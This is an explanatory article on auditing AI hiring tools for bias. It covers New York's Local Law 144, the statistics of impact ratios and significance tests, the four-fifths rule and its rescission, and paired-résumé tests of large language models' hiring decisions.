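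Language models are somewhat better at this task. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports up to 83.8% accuracy on US voter files, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that uses more than surnames, and less of the error linked to neighbourhood income. Even at 83.8%, about one person in six is mislabelled.

New York does not allow any of this in a Local Law 144 audit. DCWP tells employers who lack demographic data that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used" and directs them to other employers' records or test data. The ban avoids the errors described above, but it lets an employer base the audit on invented applicants instead of real ones whose demographics have been estimated.

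At least one published audit relied on inferred data anyway. HackerRank sells coding tests and a tool that flags candidates who may have had outside help. It had no self-reported demographic data, so it used open-source software to infer sex and race from names. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) discloses this and says the results probably count as test data, subject to DCWP's discretion. That is hard to reconcile with DCWP's answer, which offers test data as an alternative to inferred data.

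The summary reports an impact ratio of 0.87 for Black candidates, where "selected" means the tool did not flag them. It lists 1,070 Black candidates and 1,053 whose race the software could not determine. By Gerchick and colleagues' method, the ratio could be between 0.45 and 1.02. The low end is very unlikely, since it would require every unknown candidate to be Black and flagged, but the range makes 0.87 look much less reliable.

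The version on HackerRank's help site also contains an obvious error. It lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, with identical rates, but gives the total for Black candidates as 1,070. BABL AI gave the audit an overall "PASS" but stated that it had not certified the tool as "bias-free".

### A reporting standard for incomplete data

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes a standard of nine disclosures for audits that compare several ways of reducing a model's bias and recommend one.

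| Field | What the report should disclose | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method the audit could have recommended | Mistaking a change in the options for a real effect |
| 2. Criterion and margin | How the audit chose, including the accuracy it required and how it broke ties | Accepting a recommendation without knowing the rule behind it |
| 3. Equivalence class | Which methods gave identical predictions | Treating a new name for the same model as a new result |
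| 4. Seed floor | How much the result changes when the audit is rerun with complete data | Blaming missing data for ordinary random variation |
| 5. Realized availability | How many people have known and unknown demographic data | Taking the completeness of the data on trust |
| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether data are missing at random or more often for some groups | Assuming that every group is equally affected |
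| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex | Missing a harm that separate figures for race and sex hide |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group and for everyone | Mistaking a general loss of accuracy for harm to one group |
| 9. Worst-cell identity | Which group is worst off, and how often that changes | Treating an unstable finding as settled |

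The fields come from Tomar's experiment on US census survey data, in which everyone's race and sex were known. For each of four predictions, including income and employment, a mock audit compared five training methods and recommended one. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training methods to see whether the recommendation changed.

The recommendation changed in 37.3% of the comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, changed it more often, 53.8% of the time. The 37.3% is therefore weak evidence of a serious effect from missing data, which is the reason for field 4. When Tomar hid all the labels, the figure rose to 60.2%, but three of the five methods were then producing the same model and the audit was choosing among them alphabetically. Counting identical models once reduced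 the figure to 43.7%, which is the reason for field 3.

Other tests looked at who was worse off after an improvement. One method sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it widened the gap between groups defined by both or reduced accuracy for the worst-off of those groups. Few of those models were accurate enough to recommend under the audit. Among those that were, the rate was 61.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the 55.0% from changing only the seed. The method also lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the population and for the worst-off group.

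There was stronger evidence that the cut-off method changes which group is worst off. Where the method had made things worse for combined groups, the worst-off group changed in 73.4% of cases. Changing the seed alone did this 58.4% of the time.

Tomar concludes that missing labels matter less than publishing a rate without the figures needed to interpret it. The experiment does not support that conclusion for most hiring audits, because Tomar hid the labels only from the training methods and kept them for measuring the results. Under Local Law 144, the auditor usually lacks the race or sex of the people being counted. In the example above, the reported 0.90 could have been 0.66 because 100 answers were blank. Tomar also acknowledges that the reruns used different samples of people as well as different random choices, which makes the 53.8% baseline higher than it would be with different random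 choices alone. Tomar adds that no regulators or other readers have yet tried the standard.

An employer auditing a single tool has no list of methods to compare, so fields 1 and 3 hardly apply. Tomar writes that Local Law 144 already largely covers fields 5, 7 and 8. This overstates the coverage of field 8, since the city requires selection rates but no measure of accuracy.

Field 6 would add the most to a hiring audit, and it is the hardest to fill in. The employer could start by comparing outcomes. The tool in the example selected 45% of the applicants who left the question blank and 49% of those who answered (390 of 800). The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but to learn which group each of the 55 rejected applicants who left it blank belonged to, the employer would have to ask them again.

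## Calculating the fairness measures and reading them

Once an auditor has counted who was selected in each group, calculating the fairness measures takes minutes. Choosing among the measures is harder, because a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate | How does this group's chance of selection compare with the most selected group's? |
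| Two-proportion z-test | z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) | Could chance easily explain the gap? |
| False positive rate | incapable people selected / all incapable people | How many people who can't do the job get through? |
| False negative rate | capable people rejected / all capable people | How many people who can do the job does the tool miss? |
| Precision | capable people selected / everyone selected | How many of the people selected can do the job? |

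In the z-test, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups together.

The impact ratio and the z-test need only the tool's results and each person's group. The other measures also need independent evidence of who can do the job. An employer may get this from performance reviews for the people it hires, but applicants the tool rejects never get the chance to show they could do the work. The false negative rate, which probably matters most to capable applicants, is therefore the hardest to calculate.

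### The size of a gap and the evidence for it

Suppose the CV tool selects 27 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.54, or 0.74, which is below four-fifths. The overall selection rate is 47 / 100, so:

z = (0.54 − 0.40) / √(0.47 × 0.53 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 1.4

This is well short of the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would reach in about one sample in 20.

A larger employer's tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,300 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is 9.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At the men's rate, the tool would have selected 700 more women.

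The small employer fails the rule although its gap is doubtful, and the large employer passes although its gap is certain. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio would make both results easier to interpret. The interval is about 0.48 to 1.13 for the small employer and 0.83 to 0.89 for the large one. The small employer could truthfully write that it found "no statistically significant difference", although its data are also compatible with a tool that selects women at half the rate of men.

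*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The study covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by pymetrics. Across all positions together, the tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, so an audit of the pooled figures would not have found adverse impact. But when the researchers analyzed each position separately, 136 of the 772 with enough data (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

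Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. To limit their expected share among the flagged results, the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. This reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants to 10.6%, and the share for Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. The corrected figures are safer to publish, though the correction probably removed some real gaps.

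The same problem can arise within one audit. A complete Local Law 144 audit compares about 20 groups with the most selected group. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

### Small and intersecting groups

Auditors have good reason to look at combinations of sex and race. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 White men, 40 of 100 White women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and White applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and for race are all 1. But the ratio for Black men compared with White men is 0.67.

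But each division makes the groups smaller. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds such as four-fifths raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of group, a group of 20 has about a 13% chance of falling below four-fifths of that rate. A real disparity in a group that small is also hard to confirm. If the tool selects 500 of 1,000 White men and 6 of 20 Native American women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.60, but z is only 1.8, below the usual 1.96 cutoff for statistical significance.

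Ferrara wants auditors to calculate the smallest gap they could have detected in each group. In this example, the z-test would have flagged the result only if the tool had selected five or fewer of the 20 women. If an employer published that minimum gap along with "no significant difference", readers could see how weak the evidence is.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), included in Ferrara's thesis, presents a method for groups of different sizes. For large groups, the method uses a test similar to the z-test. For small groups, it simulates many selection rates that fit the observed counts and reports the range of plausible gaps. With only 20 applicants, the range will often be wide, which accurately reflects how little evidence the data provide.

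New York's 2% exclusion works less well for small groups because it depends on a group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for the audit to detect a gap of two or three percentage points. In an audit of 200, the auditor would have to include a group of five, in which one person changes the selection rate by 20 points. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage. Readers can partly make up for an exclusion by dividing the group's published rate by the highest group's rate.

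Impact ratios can't reveal disparities in traits that the auditor never recorded. Because Local Law 144 doesn't cover age, a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have perfect ratios. Age is fairly easy to add, because the formulas work just as well for age bands.

Adverse impact on disabled people is harder to measure, because many people won't disclose a disability to an employer and a single "disabled" category combines people who face very different barriers. A timed game might screen out someone with a hand tremor without affecting someone with diabetes, and an average over both groups would understate the problem. Having disabled people try the tool and checking what happens when they request an accommodation would be more informative. An employer that writes "we found no adverse impact" should list the traits it tested.

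### Why the share above the median can mislead

New York's scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Using it amounts to assuming that every employer advances half its applicants, but most employers with hundreds of applicants for a job advance far fewer.

For example, two groups of equal size might have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, a fairly small difference.

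| Who advances | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the bottom 10% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 0.95 |
| The top half | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| The top 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| The top 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.51 |

A small difference in averages has a larger proportional effect near the top of the range. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten could publish the required 0.82 without disclosing the 0.64.

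A tool can also favour one group among the highest scorers even when group averages are identical. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, consider groups with the same average score but different spreads. If two groups both average 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 14, half of each group scores above the median and the ratio is 1. But with a cut-off of 64, about 16% of the more varied group advances, compared with 1% of the other.

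To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers obtained scores from ten models at a recruitment company, along with the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. The company passed anyone who scored above 50 out of 100. The researchers checked each model once by sex and once by ethnicity, comparing the ratio at the median score with the ratio at the company's cut-off. In four of the 20 checks, the two ratios fell on different sides of 0.8 for at least one group.

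In three of the four checks, using the median hid a low ratio. One model's ratio for candidates of two or more races was 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off. In another of these checks, the ratio for Black candidates only fell from 0.80 to 0.79. In the fourth check, the median made the model look worse than it was, because the ratio for Asian candidates was just under 0.80 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off.

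Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements, the average ratio over all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The average would also have hidden the low ratio for candidates of two or more races in the model just described, because it was 0.83 for that group. The researchers accept that when the employer's cut-off is known, it is better to calculate the ratio at that cut-off. That is the simplest remedy for most employers. If the cut-off might change, the auditor could publish a table like the one above.

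All four researchers worked at Holistic AI, which sells Local Law 144 audits that use the median measure, so they had no obvious commercial reason to criticize the measure.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

When groups differ in their share of capable people, known as the base rate, an employer nearly always has to choose among the measures because no tool can treat the groups equally on all of them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that shows why, and it takes three steps to derive.

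Take a group of N people with base rate b.

1. The tool selects N × b × (1 − false negative rate) capable people.
2. For each capable person selected, it also selects (1 − precision) / precision incapable ones. With a precision of 0.8, that is one for every four.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of incapable people, N × (1 − b), gives the false positive rate:

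false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the only part of the formula that can differ is b / (1 − b). Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do, unless precision is perfect.

Suppose half of the men and a fifth of the women who apply can do the job, and the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both:

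| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 500 | 200 |
| Capable and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Capable but rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Incapable but selected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 200 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 800 = 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

An incapable man is four times as likely to get through as an incapable woman, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40.

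Adjusting the tool to remove one gap between men and women creates another. To raise the women's false positive rate to 0.20, the tool would have to select 160 incapable women. Keeping precision at 0.8 would then require 640 capable women, and there are only 200. To lower the men's rate to 0.05 at the same precision, the tool could select only 100 of the 500 capable men, so their false negative rate would rise to 0.80. The employer could instead set both error rates at 0.20 for both groups and let precision differ, but then 80% of the selected men could do the job and only half of the selected women.

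Equal error rates also conflict with equal selection rates. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate). Here the selection gap is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the two error rates add up to 1, which would make the tool no better than a random draw.

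All of this depends on how the employer measures ability. If managers underrate women, some women recorded as incapable could do the job well, and the 20% base rate is too low. An auditor who used those ratings would count rejecting one of these women as a correct decision. The arithmetic would still be right, but it would measure how closely the decisions match the managers' ratings rather than the applicants' actual ability.

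### What one reported measure leaves out

The conflict is easy to find in real data. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders ran several fairness toolkits on one model, which used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year (*How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*). In the data, the share of high earners was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women.

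The toolkit Aequitas passed the model on women's false negative rate, which was 1.12 times men's, and on the share of positive predictions that were wrong (1 minus precision), which was 1.2 times men's. It failed the model on the false positive rate, which was a third as high for women as for men. Chouldechova's identity predicts this pattern. IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360, which subtracts error rates instead of dividing them, calculated an average gap of about six percentage points and reported no bias on that measure.

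Even for selection rates, the result depended on whether AI Fairness 360 used the difference between the two groups' rates or their ratio. Non-White people's rate of positive predictions was seven percentage points lower than White people's, which the toolkit classified as no bias. It classified the ratio of the same two rates, equivalent to an impact ratio of 0.64, as bias.

Two of the three researchers worked at Eticas, which sells a rival auditing method, so they had an interest in making the free toolkits look inadequate. But readers can use the published numbers to check the contradictions.

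A company that publishes only one measure may therefore mislead readers even if the measure is correct. The vendor of the tool in the table of 2,000 applicants could write that its recommendations are "equally accurate for men and women", because precision is 0.8 for both. A critic could write that the tool selects women at 40% of the rate for men. A careful company would report both measures, explain why it gave priority to one, and list the measures it could not calculate.

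Reporting several measures helps, but a company can still pick the model that suits it from many that are about equally accurate, as in discrimination-hacking. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) tested the effect of requiring a model to pass four further checks, including one on its impact ratio. The checks reduced the room for such manipulation but did not remove it.

### Equal rates and the ability to do the job

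Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that equal impact ratios do not confirm that a model evaluates qualifications accurately. For example, hiring nurses by lottery would produce ratios close to 1 in any large audit, even though a lottery ignores qualifications.

Equal selection rates can even hide discrimination. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only strong female candidates apply. The company knows this and so deliberately accepts men and women at equal rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women could do the job, and the company accepts 50 of each. The impact ratio is 1, but the company rejects at least 30 capable women, while it has room for every capable man. A model trained on those decisions would learn a higher threshold for women and would pass an audit under Local Law 144.

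According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics used people's play in online games to train each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like people who already had the job. Playing like them may be related to doing the job well, but comparing selection rates cannot establish that, and the researchers did not test it.

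In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, treats "does it actually measure what the job requires?" as the central legal question about any screening device. She describes US disparate impact law as a protection against screens that fail this test. Even if every ratio in its audit were 1, an employer would still need a validity study to answer the question.

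### Is the four-fifths rule the legal test?

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, although many companies describe it that way. Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but courts follow a different procedure.

In court, the two sides first argue about whom to compare. If women say that a test kept them out of firefighting jobs in Brooklyn, the relevant population might be that of Brooklyn or all of New York City, and the choice can decide the case. The applicants then need an appropriate statistical test and evidence that the practice caused the gap. Even if they provide both, the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. Courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths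 rule. Watkins and colleagues conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

They blame software for spreading the confusion. Of seven fairness tools they surveyed, six suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for one, from pymetrics, described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas applied the threshold to error rates, which do not appear in the guidelines, and other tools used it for mortgages.

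The standard definition in computer science also changed the calculation by comparing each group with the majority group instead of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose White applicants are the majority, and a tool selects 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 under the guidelines but 0.90 under the computer science definition.

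In the rule's defense, most of these complaints concern its misuse. The 1978 guidelines made exceptions in both directions: a smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap might not count if it was based on small numbers. Significance tests also need to be paired with a measure of the gap's size. If a tool selects 50,000 of 100,000 men and 49,500 of 100,000 women, z is 2.2 but the ratio is 0.99, and few people would call that discrimination. The ratio is also easy to calculate, and even its critics Galdon Clavell and González Sendino accept that it works without any data on who can do the job.

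These are good reasons to keep calculating the ratio, but they do not justify a company publishing it as proof of legal compliance. Watkins and colleagues are right on that point.

The US government has criticized the guidelines for a different reason. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected to liability "based on disparate effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent". The office would also presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are related to the job, which would give employers less reason to prove that they are.

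In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its guidelines on selection procedures, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December and that liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the rule was projected to take effect in January 2027 and that the EEOC had said other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

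An employer whose website says its tool "meets the EEOC's four-fifths rule" will soon be citing a standard that the EEOC has dropped. The employer would do better to publish the ratio, the number of people in each group and the cut-off, because their meaning doesn't depend on what the agency decides.

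## Testing general-purpose language models for bias

An outcome audit needs a count of the people a system selected and rejected. The vendor of a general-purpose language model, such as Claude or GPT, has no such count before release because there are no applicants, no job to fill and no cut-off. Companies will use the same model to draft emails and write code, and some will use it to read CVs.

An employer can build a CV tool by sending each application to one of these models with a written instruction, called a prompt. The tool's impact ratio depends on the prompt, the job and the cut-off as well as the model, so two employers using the same model could get ratios of 0.95 and 0.70. For this reason, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, decline to set a threshold such as four-fifths for models without a fixed use.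 Model vendors instead publish system cards, which report a model's results on standard tests.

### Question benchmarks

One common test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a large set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. A question in its style might describe a man and a woman who applied for an engineering job, then ask which of them was bad at maths. The choices are the man, the woman and "not enough information", which is correct. A second version adds a fact that answers the question, such as the man's failed maths test, and the model should name him. The first version tests whether the model relies on a stereotype when information is missing, and the second tests whether it does so despite evidence to the contrary.

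For questions without the deciding fact, the bias score is:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of named answers that match the stereotype − 1)

If a model answers 1,000 of these questions and names somebody in 50, with 40 of the 50 matching the stereotype, its score is 0.05 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.03. That is close to zero, which would mean no lean in either direction, even though four out of five of the model's guesses matched the stereotype.

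That matters for hiring because an employer who needs a shortlist will not accept "not enough information" as an answer. A model that scores well on BBQ by being cautious may become less so when the prompt requires a choice. A 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, summarised in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence for this. Across three tasks, bias was negligible in benchmark answers and most pronounced in advice on salary negotiation.

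### What vendors put in their system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, devotes about seven of its 200-odd pages to bias and integrity. These pages cover political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity, the same three tests Anthropic listed in a card from June. None of them tests hiring decisions.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the September card itself. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so an employer has to check which of the two a result describes. Results also depend on the prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it uses on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An employer that connects its CV tool to the model with its own prompt does not get those instructions.

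Summaries of these tests can be too general to use. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that on bias and integrity, among other areas, Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8". A reader who doesn't know the older model's results can't tell from this how large any gap is.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts and reported a 30% reduction, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. OpenAI ran the test itself and acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. A 30% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.7%. The test concerned the slant of the model's answers, not its treatment of applicants.

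OpenAI has also compared its chatbot's replies to users from different backgrounds. Raman and colleagues cite this as a study that only a company with access to sensitive internal data could do. The study is closer to a bias audit because it compares groups of people, but those people were the chatbot's users. In CV screening, the user is the recruiter, and the applicant never talks to the model.

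Cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, adding, among other changes, a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally to bias tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model has its own card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An employer that switched from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 that day could no longer rely on the September card.

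Outside reviewers can check how well a card reports its tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the transparency and verifiability of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but doesn't test the models. Other researchers have tested how models from all three companies treat job applicants, mostly with paired tests.

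### A paired test on résumés, step by step

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models by changing only the candidate's name:

1. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. One had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
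2. They sent each profile to the model separately. The prompt gave the model the role of a hiring manager, described the job, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They used settings that make the model choose its most probable answer, to limit random variation.
3. They compared the two answers in each pair. Pairs with the same answer add nothing to the gap.

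GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, said yes only to the White name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. The average difference is:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names

The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary from sample to sample, depends mainly on the number of split pairs:

√(953 + 443 − (953 − 443)² / 24,024) / 24,024 = 0.155 percentage points

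The 95% confidence interval is 2.12 ± 1.96 × 0.155, or about 1.82 to 2.43 points. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, although each advertisement appears in four pairs. Gao and colleagues allowed for that by redrawing the advertisements at random 2,000 times and recalculating the gap, and got the same interval.

The impact ratio depends on the selection rates as well as the gap in points. If the model advanced 50% of the White names, a gap of 2.12 points would give the Black names a ratio of 0.96. If it advanced only 10%, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.79, just below four-fifths.

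None of the other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, significantly favoured White names. Four had no significant gap, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 points (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 3.01 points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.70 points. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and had no significant gap in 2026, so an employer cannot assume that a result for one model holds for its successor.

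A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but its average gap was 3 points because most of the changes cancelled out. An applicant who loses an interview because of a name is still harmed, even if another applicant gains one.

### Why paired tests give different answers

Paired tests can disagree about which group a model favours, partly because they test different outputs. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for the man. Keita and colleagues also found a pay gap. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate salaries in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior HR expert. The average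 estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. An employer whose tool shortlists candidates and suggests salaries would need to test both outputs.

The result also depends on which details are changed. Keita and colleagues varied names, titles and pronouns, but also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They then repeated the test on 300 résumés, using identical descriptions for men and women. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

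Combining results for different groups can hide differences between them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a test by An and colleagues with over 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

Some testers show the model two résumés at once and ask it to choose. The model may choose whichever comes first, so *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models, ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a model always chose the first résumé, each candidate would win one of the two comparisons, and the tester would not mistake the effect of order for bias.

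### Realistic details in the prompt

Gao and colleagues told the model little about the employer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models with prompts containing the kind of material a real company might include. Marks works at Anthropic, whose models were among those tested.

They used real IT résumés, 111 in most runs, and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The model decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of principles. The simple version of the prompt contained little else besides the résumé. A realistic version added job locations, the name of the employer (such as Meta) and a description of the company's culture from its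 careers page.

The table averages their published results over the four instructions. A positive gap means that the model accepted more Black candidates.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt (points) | Gap, Meta prompt (points) | White candidates' impact ratio, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.88 |
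| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.97 |

Gaps between men and women were generally smaller and favoured women. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, so those passages don't seem to explain why the gaps favoured women.

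Part of the increase may come from lower acceptance rates. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates under the simple prompt and 40% under the Meta prompt. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. But acceptance rates cannot explain the whole increase. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82% of candidates under both one of the simple prompts and one of the Meta prompts, yet the gap was 1.4 points with the simple prompt and 7.5 with the Meta prompt.

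No instruction reliably prevented the problem. With the Meta prompt, Mistral's gap ranged from 4.1 to 14.9 points depending on the instruction. A stern warning about legal consequences produced Mistral's smallest gap but one of Gemini's largest, 10.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks also asked models to explain their reasoning before answering. They report that this removed the gap until they told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their figures for GPT-4o fit this pattern less closely. Its average gap was 3.8 points with reasoning and rose only slightly, to 4.6, with the added instruction. But with that instruction the model accepted only about a fifth of candidates, and the impact ratio for White candidates fell from 0.95 to 0.79, a drop that an employer tracking only the gap in points would have missed.

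Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender signal changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the bias. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable government experience. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly citing a lack of experience at modern tech companies.

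Removing names would not solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. Mistral's average gap was 7.6 points.

The researchers' remedy changes the model's internal calculations. They average the model's internal values for text associated with each group and use the difference to find a direction that represents race or gender. While the model reads a résumé, they shift its values along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 points in all four models they tested. It also raised Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate from 54% to 67%, so an employer would have to recheck its cut-off. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model over the internet can't use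 it.

Karvonen and Marks's study covers one occupation, two races and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description. Gao and colleagues later found gaps in the same direction in newer models, but the largest was 3 points. They used different jobs and did not add company culture or instructions against bias, so their result is not a failed replication. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, so neither study covers Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The lasting lesson from Karvonen and Marks is that a test with a simple prompt is weak evidence about a tool that uses a detailed one.

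### Dividing the work between vendor and deployer

Raman and colleagues distinguish three levels at which AI can be unfair, and the evidence for each sits with different organisations.

| Level | What could go wrong with a CV tool | Who is best placed to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model scores matched CVs differently | The model's vendor, and the deployer with its own prompt |
| System | Recruiters who use the scores interview fewer women | The deployer |
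| Society | Many employers use one model, and it rejects the same people everywhere | Researchers and regulators, if vendors disclose who uses the model |

They ask vendors to study how their development decisions affect bias later on, or to disclose enough for outsiders to do so. They also ask vendors to disclose which organisations use their models and in what fields, because otherwise the vendor and deployer of a discriminatory tool can each blame the other. They do not ask vendors to publish their training data, partly because researchers do not yet know how to predict a tool's fairness from it.

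They also don't expect vendors to remove all bias in advance. A model trained never to produce racist language may be useless for the socially valuable task of finding old property deeds that barred Black buyers.

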